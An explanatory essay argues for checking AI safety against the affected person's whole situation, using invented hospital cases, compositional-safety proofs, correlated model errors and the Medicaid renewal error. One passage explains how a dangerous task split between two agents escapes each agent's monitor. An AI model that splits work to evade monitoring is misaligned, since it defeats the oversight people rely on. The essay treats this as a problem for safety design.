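# Defining Safety over the Affected Person Instead of the AI Agent

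## What it means to define safety over the affected person

Defining safety over the affected person means evaluating automated systems against a requirement for that person's situation, which must be met whichever systems acted on it. The affected person may be a patient, a benefit claimant, a customer or a user, and need not operate any of the systems. Most evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) instead judge the output of a single system. When several systems act on one person's situation, the two methods can give opposite results for the same events.

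In an invented example, a 62-year-old woman has a chest scan after a fall. The scan shows a small nodule in her lung, probably harmless but possibly an early cancer, and the radiologist asks for a repeat scan within 90 days. Four automated systems then handle her case: a program that writes her discharge summary, the hospital's scheduler, a reminder service and her insurer's approval system.

| Day | What the system does | The check it passes | The patient's situation afterwards |
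|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The summary writer lists the nodule and the 90-day advice | The summary matches the chart | Scan due by day 90, nothing booked |
| 4 | The scheduler holds a slot on day 75 and sends the insurer a request, with the summary attached | The slot falls inside the 90 days and clashes with nothing | Slot on hold, approval pending |
| 6 | The approval system needs the radiologist's full report and returns the request to its sender, the scheduler | The decision follows the coverage rules and arrives on time | Slot on hold, a document missing |
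| 36 | The approval system closes the request after 30 days without a reply | The closure follows the rules | Slot on hold, no approval |
| 37 | The scheduler releases the slot | No unapproved scan stays on the calendar | Nothing booked |
| 68 | The reminder service, which writes a week before confirmed appointments, sends nothing | Every confirmed appointment gets its reminder | Nothing booked |
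| 90 | Nothing | None applies | Deadline over, no scan |

The scheduler cannot send documents because nobody asked for that function, and the insurer's rules do not require its system to follow up when it gets no reply. All four systems have passed, but the patient has read her summary and is waiting for a letter.

### States, traces and monitors

The table's third column holds agent-level evaluations, which judge one AI system by its own outputs or actions, without considering what other systems do to the same person. The fourth column holds the patient's state, which is whatever matters about her situation at a given moment. Someone has to choose what the state includes. If it recorded only "scan due" and "scan done", it would look the same from day 1 to day 89.

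A touchpoint is any occasion on which an automated system acts on, decides about or communicates with the person. The patient has five touchpoints, on days 1, 4, 6, 36 and 37. The reminder service sent nothing on day 68, and a drawback of listing only touchpoints is that the list leaves out this failure.

A person-level property is a condition on a person's state or history that must hold regardless of which systems acted. For example, "She has a repeat scan by day 90" is a person-level property that doesn't mention any system. Checking such a property requires a trace and a monitor. The trace is the time-ordered record of events about one person, drawn from all the systems involved. The monitor is a program that reads the trace and reports a verdict.

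Traces and monitors come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks systems by watching them run. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and undecided. The third is necessary because a monitor observes only the beginning of a run, and usually only part of that. In one of Bollig's examples, runs with a hidden error look identical to runs without it, so no monitor can tell them apart. The same could happen with the nodule patient. If she has her scan at a hospital outside the trace, her record looks the same as if she had no scan.

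### Bad things that never happen, good things that must

The simplest person-level property is an invariant, which must hold at every moment. For example, the total dose of a painkiller that all prescribers and advice services have told a patient to take must never exceed a set limit.

Invariants belong to a larger family that computer scientists call safety properties. The word is narrower here than in ordinary speech. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens, and its counterpart, a liveness property, stipulates that some good thing eventually does. Leslie Lamport described the pair in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, settled the definitions that people still use. They treat an execution as an endless sequence of states, σ, and write σᵢ for its first i states. A property P is then:

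- a safety property if, whenever σ violates P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation whatever also violates P;
- a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, so it can still be satisfied after any finite history.

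"The patient eventually has a repeat scan" is a liveness property. She may still have one at any time while she is alive, so until she dies, a monitor that reads her trace can't report a violation. "She has a repeat scan by day 90" is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, because once day 90 ends without a scan, no later event can undo the violation. The obligations in a person-level check, the things that somebody must do for the person, therefore need dates so that a record can show when they have been broken.

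The same definitions determine when a monitor can stop reading observations. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a stretch of observations definitive when every possible continuation gives the same answer. For the nodule patient, a scan on day 34 is definitive, and so is reaching the end of day 90 without one. Until one of these happens, the verdict is "undecided", which is accurate but doesn't help a nurse who wants to know on day 40 whether to worry. A useful check would therefore add earlier conditions, such as an approved booking by day 45.

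Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose a hospital requires that a patient's case stay open until she has had a scan. The safety half of this requirement forbids closing the case before the scan, and the liveness half requires that the scan eventually happen. The hospital can satisfy the safety half without ever scanning her by leaving the case open forever, and cases handled this way accumulate on its worklist.

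Wayne's *safety and liveness* describes how engineers make such conditions easier to check. They add a variable that records the history, which turns a condition on a whole history into an invariant. For the nodule patient, the variable could be a counter that tracks the days since the radiologist's advice and stops when the scan takes place. The property becomes "the counter never exceeds 90", which a program can test by looking at one state at a time. Writing harder conditions usually takes temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states.

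### Whose trajectory

Evaluators of AI agents already commonly treat safety as something that unfolds over time. These agents pursue a goal through many steps and use tools such as search, email or a database, and evaluators call the sequence of steps a trajectory. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, averaging nine turns each. Each trajectory is a complete interaction, including the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and has a single verdict of safe or unsafe. In some, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. The benchmark tests how well models can identify the unsafe trajectories after reading them in full. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, did best overall. It caught 87 per cent of the unsafe trajectories, but nearly a third of those it flagged as unsafe were labelled safe.

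This is a real advance on grading single answers, and the benchmark does label the harm each unsafe sequence leads to, including physical and financial harm. But the trajectory it grades is the agent's. A judge given the scheduler's steps on days 4 and 37 should answer "safe", because they show only a sensible booking and a cancellation that followed the rules. It would have no steps to read from the reminder service. The person's trajectory, by contrast, is the sequence of states the person passes through, here from "scan due" to "deadline over, no scan". It crosses all four systems and includes long stretches in which no agent does anything.

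A survey of the wider literature suggests that this is usual. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating AI agents and argues that testers should judge trajectories in context, since failures often arise between components. It sorts the papers under five concerns: behaviour, safety, validity over time, regulation, and multi-agent systems. Behaviour accounts for 105 papers and validity over time for 14, though these counts don't measure the papers' quality. None of the five categories follows the affected person. The multi-agent category comes closest to the nodule patient's problem, but her four systems are hardly a team of agents, since they have different owners and exchange one form.

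Medical research has come closer to defining safety over the affected person. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) examines the pathway from an AI output to a patient's outcome, including whether anyone notices the output, trusts it and acts on it. It cites two studies from Kenyan primary care that show how much outputs and outcomes can differ. In one, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. The other, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Measuring harm to patients instead of faults in outputs can therefore lower an estimate of harm as well as raise it. However, outcomes measured at 14 days would not capture harm related to a scan due at 90 days. The paper's pathway also starts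 with an AI output, whereas the nodule patient's trouble did not start with a faulty output.

### Hazards as states of a whole system

The claim that good parts do not guarantee a safe whole is much older than AI agents. Its best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on accidents in aviation, spaceflight and industry. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) distinguishes reliability, a component's record of meeting its specification, from safety, the absence of unacceptable losses. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident,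 because the legs and the software had both met their requirements. She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Computer scientists have since proved formally that safe parts can make an unsafe whole.

Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) applies this to hospitals, using laboratory results as an example. A laboratory can analyse specimens badly, but the adverse events that are hardest to prevent come from flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician, perhaps through the electronic record, so better analysis would not prevent them.

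Person-level safety borrows most directly from Leveson's way of writing a requirement. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to her method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. The handbook tells analysts to leave individual components out of the description, because naming a cause too early hides the other causes. Analysts then invert the hazard to get the constraint. For the nodule patient, the loss is a cancer found too late. The hazard is that day 90 passes without a scan, the worst-case condition is that the nodule is malignant, and the constraint is that she has the scan by day 90. The handbook also allows a fallback constraint, which requires somebody to detect the hazard and limit the damage if it occurs anyway.

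Under this definition, a hazard need not end in a loss. Even if the nodule proves harmless, the patient was at risk given what anyone knew at the time, so an alarm on day 91 would not have been a false one. The definition also requires someone to decide where the system's boundary lies, because a hazard belongs to a system. The handbook advises drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers can at least partly control. An aircraft maker can do that, but the nodule patient's system would have to include a hospital and an insurer, and nobody designs or runs the two together. Leveson's approach makes it easier to state the safety requirement than to find someone to enforce it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which reviews lessons from past disasters for AI, lists as an open question whether her accident model is as useful for AI systems.

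### How many systems reach one patient

Defining safety over the affected person matters mainly when a patient encounters several AI tools at once. The best recent US figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Of these, 81 per cent used AI, and those that reported any use averaged 9.4 of the 16 uses listed. The uses closest to the nodule patient's systems are common: 53 per cent of hospitals used AI for scheduling, 42 per cent to write messages to patients, 30 per cent to prepare requests for insurers' approval, and 26 per cent to summarise a chart when a patient moves to other care. At most about a quarter of hospitals could therefore have had all four. The survey counts uses per hospital, so it doesn't show how many tools were used for any one patient,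 and it leaves out the insurer's own system.

The tools also come from different makers. Among hospitals that generate patient messages with AI, 77 per cent rely solely on their electronic records supplier, while 83 per cent of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot rely solely on other makers. So someone testing one product has no particular reason to have seen the other.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes the same crowding from a nurse's point of view. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' accounts, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a twelve-hour shift, including a scheduling system, fall alerts and an on-screen "AI nurse" that discharges patients. One elderly man throws a shoe at the screen. The AI nurse cannot parse his accent, and he does not understand how to follow up with the specialists. The story is an illustration and counts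 the tools around a nurse rather than a patient, but the man's difficulty is close to the nodule patient's.

*Patient Safety in the Era of AI* (Adams, Austad and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the US National Academy of Medicine, argues that existing safety strategies have paid too little attention to interactions among the parts of health care, and that AI agents are now coupling those parts more tightly. It calls for a system "accountable to the person receiving care" but does not explain how to check whether a system meets that standard.

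### What has to be tested

The nodule patient's story was invented to favor person-level checks, so it cannot show whether they are worth having. An engineer could fairly argue that the scheduler's specification was at fault because it should have covered returned requests, and that a joint test of the scheduler and the approval system would have found the problem. That is true of this fault, once someone knows where to look. But nine systems make 36 pairs, and some faults appear only when three systems interact. Real cases are needed to determine how many harms, if any, person-level checks find that better specifications and joint tests would miss.

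Person-level monitoring also has drawbacks. To check one condition for one woman, someone must join the hospital's records to the insurer's, which both may be unwilling or forbidden to share. If she had her scan elsewhere, the monitor raises a false alarm and a clerk spends an afternoon investigating it. If she considered the scan and declined it, the alarm is an intrusion, unless a recorded refusal also satisfies the safety property. A fair trial would run the separate checks, the joint tests and the person-level monitor on the same patients, then compare the number of missed scans that only the monitor finds with the number of people it troubles needlessly.

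## Harms that separate checks on each system miss

A person-level property is worth the added effort mainly for harms that even better specifications and tests of individual systems would miss. These harms arise in four main ways.

One such harm comes from a gap between systems, where the person needs a task done and no system is responsible for it. This happened to the nodule patient when her insurer returned a request and no system answered it.

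Harm can also accumulate across systems. Suppose a surgery's prescribing program puts a man on 3,000 mg of paracetamol a day for his back, and a pharmacy's advice service then recommends a cold remedy that adds 2,000 mg. Each amount is below the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day, but together they total 5,000 mg. Deductions from a benefit payment add up in the same way, which is why some benefit systems cap the total.

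Some actions are dangerous in combination even though there is no total limit for them to exceed. For example, a heart clinic's program prescribes a nitrate for a man's chest pain, and an online pharmacy's program approves sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, for the same man. Each drug suits the complaint it treats, but together they can lower his blood pressure enough to kill him.

Finally, a person may face a systemic failure, in which every system available to them fails them. Suppose a woman with slurred speech after a stroke has to read out her patient number by phone, and the speech recognisers at the hospital, the pharmacy and the insurer all get it wrong. Each recogniser may still have met its accuracy target, because a target of 95 per cent allows failures on 5 per cent of calls, even if the same people make all of those calls.

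### Safe alone, unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that separate checks can fail when agents are combined. It describes each agent by its set of capabilities and adds rules of the form "anyone with all of these also gets that". The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that follows from A when the rules are applied until they yield nothing new. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden outcomes.

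For the heart patient, the proof needs two drugs (a nitrate and sildenafil), one forbidden outcome (collapse), and one rule (the two drugs together lead to collapse).

- The clinic's set is A = {nitrate}. The rule needs sildenafil as well, so cl(A) = {nitrate}, which is safe.
- The pharmacy's set is B = {sildenafil}. The rule needs a nitrate as well, so cl(B) = {sildenafil}, which is also safe.
- The patient gets A ∪ B = {nitrate, sildenafil}. Now the rule applies, so cl(A ∪ B) = {nitrate, sildenafil, collapse}, which is unsafe.

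Two safe sets can therefore have an unsafe union. No test of either program alone would reveal the danger, because neither can cause the collapse by itself.

Spera concedes that logicians and security engineers have known this kind of failure for decades. Separate checks miss a combination only when a rule has several preconditions and different agents supply them. If every rule had only one precondition, cl(A ∪ B) would always equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), because each chain of consequences would start from a single item, and some agent already had that item when its tester examined it. Spera found joint requirements in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded agent runs that used several tools. Those were ordinary dependencies, such as an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel, so the figure doesn't measure how often joint requirements are dangerous.

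The same paper gives a check that does work. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe and removing any one item makes it safe. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimally unsafe set. Pharmacists already keep lists of such sets as drug interaction tables, and the pool is the patient's full list of medicines. The check is therefore on a person-level property, that the medicines he is taking include no combination in the table. It has to cover more than pairs, because an ACE inhibitor (a common blood pressure drug), a diuretic and a painkiller such as ibuprofen can injure the kidneys when a patient takes all three, with less risk from any two.

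In Spera's model, an agent never loses a capability. This fits medicine badly, because a patient who finished his nitrates last year can take sildenafil now. A real check needs each drug's start and stop dates, or it will raise false alarms.

Hospitals often buy tools based on a separate certificate for each one. Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that such certificates cannot identify all the safe pairs and only those. In their example, senders and receivers are numbered. Each sender sends its own number and stops. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets its own number, and otherwise stops. Every agent is safe in isolation, since senders never run anything and a receiver on its own gets no message. A sender and receiver are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match.

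Suppose an inspector wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both its members are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on it. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. The list then contains sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together, so no such list can exist. The inspector could still use a more cautious list that leaves out every receiver, much as a regulator could ban sildenafil because some men take nitrates, but this would ban many harmless pairs.

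### When every system fails the same person

Separate tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory worker who spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 per cent. A benchmark might reject the assistant as unsafe. But if the two miss hazards independently, together they miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20 per cent for the worker alone.

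The benefit depends on that independence. If the assistant overlooked everything the worker overlooked, the joint rate would stay at 20 per cent. Radpour expects human and AI errors to be largely unrelated as long as the AI only advises. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as less certain, because a language model trained on medical writing may have learned the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. It recommends measuring the overlap in errors by giving clinicians and the model the same cases.

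*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) records outcomes in a failure matrix, which has a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system got the person wrong and 0 if it got the person right. The average of a column is that system's error rate, which is what an agent-level evaluation reports. A row shows how all the systems treated one person, and a row of ones is a systemic failure. In the paper's example, three firms each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates, so each firm's error rate is 20 per cent whichever candidates it rejects. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If each firm rejects different people, everyone gets at least two.

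To see which case is closer to reality, they filled in the matrix for commercial systems sold between 2020 and 2022. One of their eleven datasets has about 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, which speech recognisers from Microsoft, IBM and Google had to identify. The three error rates were 0.217, 0.259 and 0.472. If the errors were independent, all three recognisers would fail on

0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 0.027,

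or 2.7 per cent of recordings, which is about 53 of them. They actually failed together on 12.9 per cent, or about 258.

So trying another line helps a caller much less than expected from the error rates. If the systems failed independently, a caller whom the best recogniser failed would have a 12 per cent chance of failing with the other two as well. In the data, the figure was 59 per cent. These figures are for recordings rather than people, and one speaker may account for many recordings. Still, in all eleven datasets, shared failures were more common than they would be if the systems failed independently.

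Improving the systems did little to reduce systemic failures, the cases that every system gets wrong. Toups and colleagues looked at every instance in which one of three competing systems became at least half a percentage point more accurate within a year. Cases that all the other systems also failed made up 27 per cent of the errors the system could have fixed, but only about 10 per cent of those it did fix. Amazon's program for judging the tone of takeaway reviews written in Chinese fixed 78 systemic failures between 2020 and 2021 and created 78 new ones. A company can thus report a real gain in accuracy while the number of systemic failures stays the same.

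Human experts are not always an independent backup either. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than those of two AI models. The models' rate of shared failure, however, varied with skin colour. On the darkest skin, it was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected if their errors were independent, and on the lightest it was 1.5 points below. The dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin colour.

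### Whether language models share their errors

Most of the tools around a patient today use language models instead of those older recognisers and classifiers. The best evidence that these models also make similar errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 of them. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that errors may become more alike as models improve.

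This measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it shows that they make the same mistakes but not how often both fail. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is closer to the affected person's problem. Twenty firms each use a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure is an upper limit on wrongful exclusion.

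*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as causes. However, forecasting is a weak test of shared flaws because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The medical evidence is more encouraging. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) reports tests of 12 leading models on 211 distinct language-model mistakes confirmed by medical experts. Only a few of the mistakes were common to all 12 models, and some newer versions avoided mistakes their predecessors had made. But a patient is more likely to have access to three systems than 12, and all three can fail her even when a fourth that she can't use would have worked.

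*LiveMedBench* (2026) compared each model's 100 worst cases and found an average overlap of 0.24 between models, which it describes as low. Overlap here is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At 0.24, two models share about 39 of their 100 worst cases, a substantial minority. Two random lists of 100 from a bank of 1,000 cases would share about 10.

Highly accurate models don't have to fail the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. A hospital could choose systems that disagree in this way, but it would need a failure matrix, which shows whom each system fails, because the accuracy scores would be the same.

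### Some cases may simply be hard

One objection is that any recogniser would fail on a mumbled digit, in which case shared failures would come from the recordings, not the systems.

Differences in difficulty between recordings could explain much of the result for spoken digits. Suppose that all the errors fell on the same 47.2 per cent of recordings, the smallest group that could contain all the weakest recogniser's errors, and were independent within that group. All three recognisers would then fail together on 11.9 per cent of recordings, close to the 12.9 per cent observed. This assumption is extreme, because it means that no recogniser ever fails on the other 52.8 per cent. Across all eleven datasets, Toups and colleagues could reproduce the results by assuming that roughly a quarter of cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average.

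The direct tests of difficulty gave mixed results. In one dataset, ten people had labelled the emotion on each face. Even on faces where all ten agreed, the systems failed together more often than independence predicts, so human uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. The results on photographs of skin lesions supported the objection. Where both dermatologists were right, the AI models failed together about as often as independence predicts. They failed together more often than that where both dermatologists were wrong, though that group had only 155 images.

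For language models, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. They gave each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i two numbers: dᵢ, which is lower for harder questions, and aᵢ, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is then

Pr(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

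where Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. Once they allowed for difficulty in this way, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed.

The method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own errors. If every model fails a question because they all learned from the same flawed text, the method classes the question as hard and the results don't show the shared flaw. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 models that predicted people's incomes, all of a type called random forests. The forests seemed to err independently when analysed by themselves, but their shared errors became visible when the researchers added models of other types. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently complex account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

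The results were inconclusive for one of the two question sets, which covers 72 models, many from large companies. For the other, which covers 451 mostly open models, the remaining pattern of shared failures was related to who made the models and how. Question difficulty does not explain that relationship, so at least some shared failures come from the models themselves.

The objection matters less to the affected person than it seems to. Toups and colleagues point out that systemic failure has the same consequences whatever its cause, and the woman with slurred speech can't get through either way. The cause matters when someone chooses a remedy. A different kind of recogniser may help her if the current ones share a flaw, but if no machine can make out her speech, she needs a person to answer the phone.

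### The real fault may be missing context

Another objection is that the heart patient was in danger because the clinic's program had incomplete input, and that it would have withheld the nitrate if the input had included the sildenafil. A tester can check this with an ordinary agent-level evaluation, by giving the program a chart that lists sildenafil and seeing what it prescribes. Experiments that give evaluators of AI assistants the user's circumstances follow the same reasoning. This is a good answer for harms that come from accumulation or combinations, and sometimes the one that needs fewer resources.

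Models can fail to use the context they are given. *LiveMedBench* sorted the errors in leading models' worst cases and found that 35 to 48 per cent came from neglecting the patient's circumstances or failing to integrate them. Invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for 8 per cent or less. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a test of diagnosis from contradictory evidence, found that two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, made nearly half their errors because they failed to combine several pieces of evidence.

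Agents that have to look up context themselves may stop searching too soon. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found that ending the search early was among the most common errors of 17 models. However, reviewers found errors of any kind in only 8.8 per cent of 1,008 evaluations, and none that could have directly harmed a patient. All these are faults of a single agent, so they justify better agent-level tests as much as person-level checks.

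Other harms would remain even if every agent used its context perfectly. If the clinic's and the pharmacy's programs both read the chart at 9:00 and both prescribe at 9:01, each has used the full record and the patient still gets both drugs. When the harm comes from a gap, no agent acts, so there is no agent to give more context to. The speech recognisers had the caller's whole message and still got it wrong.

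Context is also hard to supply when systems have different owners. Franco and Gershenson compare a dangerous task that one agent carries out with the same task split between two. A single monitor can read every step one agent takes, but it still has to recognise the danger. When the task is split, each agent's monitor reads only half the steps, and neither half is dangerous by itself. A monitor that read both agents' contexts would again cover every step, but the agents may have different owners.

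Sending the context to every agent requires the same agreement between those parties as a person-level monitor does, and it may be more intrusive. With five prescribing systems, all five would hold the man's full list of medicines, including the sildenafil he may have preferred to buy discreetly. A single separate monitor could hold the list instead and send out only a warning.

### When separate checks are enough

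Separate checks are enough when a safety property can be split into independent conditions, one per system, that together keep the person safe. "No system sends the patient's diagnosis to her employer" can be split this way because each violation is committed by a single system. Testing each system against this rule would find every violation that a person-level monitor could find, without combining records across systems.

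A property that can't be checked separately on each system can often be replaced by a stricter one that can. For a cap on a total, each system gets a fixed share in advance. If system i may contribute at most cᵢ, and the shares c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ add up to no more than the cap, then the total can't exceed the cap. The other kinds of harm have their own substitutes, each with a drawback.

| Harm | Person-level property | Stricter condition on single systems | Price |
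|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | The scan takes place by day 90 | One named system must pursue the scan until it takes place | Covers only the tasks that someone thought to assign |
| Accumulation | At most 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day in total | The surgery's program stays within 3,000 mg and the pharmacy's within 1,000 mg | Unused allowance |
| Combination | Never a nitrate and sildenafil together | The online pharmacy never approves sildenafil | Men who could safely take it have to get it elsewhere |
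| Systemic failure | Every caller gets through on at least one line | One staffed line must work for every caller | Wages |

To pursue the scan until it takes place, the named system has to find out what the hospital and the insurer have done. It is therefore a small person-level monitor that tracks a single obligation.

Fixed shares require no data sharing, but they can leave part of a patient's allowance unused. Under the split in the table, the pharmacy's service must refuse the 2,000 mg cold remedy even to a customer who takes no other paracetamol, and the surgery can't prescribe the full 4,000 mg to a patient who gets none elsewhere. The shares also bind only the systems that agreed to them, so they can't guarantee that a patient stays within the daily limit if the patient also takes paracetamol from a supermarket. A hospital might accept these drawbacks with two suppliers, but with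 ten suppliers and equal shares, each could recommend only 400 mg a day, less than one standard 500 mg tablet.

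## Choosing whom to track and joining their records

Anyone building a person-level monitor first has to decide whose situation it follows. The unit of tracking is whatever the property is attached to, which may be a person, a household, a case, an account or an episode of care. Organisations often take this unit from their existing software without considering the alternatives. In 2023, US officials found that about half a million people had lost their health insurance because of the wrong unit of tracking.

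### The Medicaid renewal error

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. During the coronavirus pandemic, states could not end anyone's coverage, and enrolment grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023 (Lieb, *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*, 2023). When the ban expired that spring, every state had to review all its enrollees.

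A renewal often starts with a computer program that checks data the state already holds, such as wage records. If the data confirm that someone is eligible, the state must renew their coverage without asking them for anything. Otherwise, the state sends them a form, and if nobody replies, coverage ends.

Federal rules apply this check to each individual, but many states' programs applied it to households. Suppose a mother earns too much for Medicaid, but her son qualifies under the higher income limit for children. The program finds one member it cannot renew and sends a form to the whole household. The mother knows she earns too much, so she doesn't answer, and both lose coverage even though the state's data had shown that the son was eligible.

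Georgetown CCF's *Breaking News*, an analysis from a research centre on children's health coverage, suggests that the fault had been removing eligible people from coverage for a decade and that the 2023 reviews only sped up the removals. The federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), wrote to every state on 30 August. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington DC had reported the fault, and nearly 500,000 people were to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Those states had to restore the lost coverage. They also had to stop ending affected people's coverage over unanswered forms, unless they could ensure that no eligible person would lose coverage through the fault.

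New York had wrongly dropped about 70,000 people in three months, including about 41,000 children. Officials in Nevada and Pennsylvania each said the number in their state could exceed 100,000, while Massachusetts counted about 4,800, none of them children. Several state directors told Lieb they had not known they were breaking a rule. New York had staff review household members one by one until contractors could repair the program.

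A monitor that tracked households would have reported nothing wrong, because every household that failed the check got a form and only those that didn't reply lost coverage. The son's record violates the person-level property, which is that nobody loses coverage while the state's data show they are eligible. Checking this property required no data sharing, since one agency held all the data.

An ordinary test of the renewal program on a mixed household would also have found the fault, but only if the tester knew that the rule applied to individuals. So the case is better evidence for choosing the right unit than for monitoring. Georgetown CCF also points out a warning sign that can be checked without individual records. Children are more likely than adults to remain eligible, so their share of people dropped should be clearly smaller than their share of people enrolled.

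### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | A property that suits it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Nobody takes a nitrate with sildenafil | Harm to a family as a whole, such as eviction |
| Household | Deductions leave the family enough for rent | One member's loss when the others are fine |
| Case | Every request gets a decision within 30 days | Whatever happens after the case closes |
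| Account | Losses stay below the account's limit | The customer's other accounts |
| Episode of care | A patient with sepsis gets antibiotics promptly | Anything due after discharge |

Narrow units such as accounts or cases are easy to track because the organisation already numbers them, and they limit how much anyone learns about a person. But online gamblers hold three accounts on average, according to Wiggin's *Gambling Commission publishes update on the Single Customer View industry challenge*, so a £100 limit on each account may let one customer lose £300. *All-cause mortality, adverse events and associated factors following endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography* describes how English hospital statistics record care by episode and use a patient number to join the episodes. Without such a number, no one could follow the nodule patient through these records after discharge. Her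 insurer's case closed on day 36, so neither the hospital episode nor the insurance case extended to day 90.

The safest default is to attach the safety property to whoever would suffer the harm and to keep links to the household, case and account. For most harms in this field, the one who suffers is an individual person. But a family that shares one rent payment can only be evicted together, so for eviction the property belongs to the household.

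A property also needs a time window, the stretch of history over which the monitor checks it. Suppose a man takes 3,000 mg of paracetamol between 6 p.m. and midnight, and another 3,000 mg between midnight and 6 a.m. A monitor that totals doses by calendar day finds 3,000 mg on each day, below the limit of 4,000 mg, while one that totals doses over the previous 24 hours finds 6,000 mg.

Longer windows catch slower harms but require keeping more of the person's history, including facts that no longer apply. For an obligation, the natural window runs from the event that creates it to its deadline. If there is no deadline, someone has to pick an expiry date, as OpenAI has done for the safety summaries it keeps of users' earlier conversations.

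### Events that involve more than one person

Some events concern several people at once, like the form sent to the mother and son. Process mining, the branch of computer science that reconstructs how organisations work from their event records, traditionally files each event under exactly one case. An object-centric event log drops this restriction. As Kumar (2026), in *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes*, defines it, the log is a finite set of events, each with an identifier, an activity, a time, attributes and a set of objects. Each object has a type, such as "person" or "form", and one event can refer to many objects. The family's renewal might look like this:

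| Event | Date | Activity | People | Household | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June | Wage check: over the limit | Mother | H | None |
| 2 | 1 June | Wage check: within the limit | Son | H | None |
| 3 | 2 June | Form posted | Mother, son | H | F |
| 4 | 2 July | Coverage ended, no reply | Mother, son | H | F |

Older tools need a flat log, with one list of events per case. To make this log, an analyst picks a column and copies each event into the list for every item it has in that column.

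- Flattened by person, the log gives the mother events 1, 3 and 4 and the son events 2, 3 and 4. The son's list shows the violation, but event 3 now appears twice, so a count across both lists finds two forms where the state posted one.
- Flattened by household, the log is a single list of events 1 to 4. Nothing appears twice, but the list no longer connects "within the limit" to the son, so it doesn't show that an eligible person lost coverage.
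- Flattened by form, the log keeps only events 3 and 4. The wage checks disappear because they involved no form.

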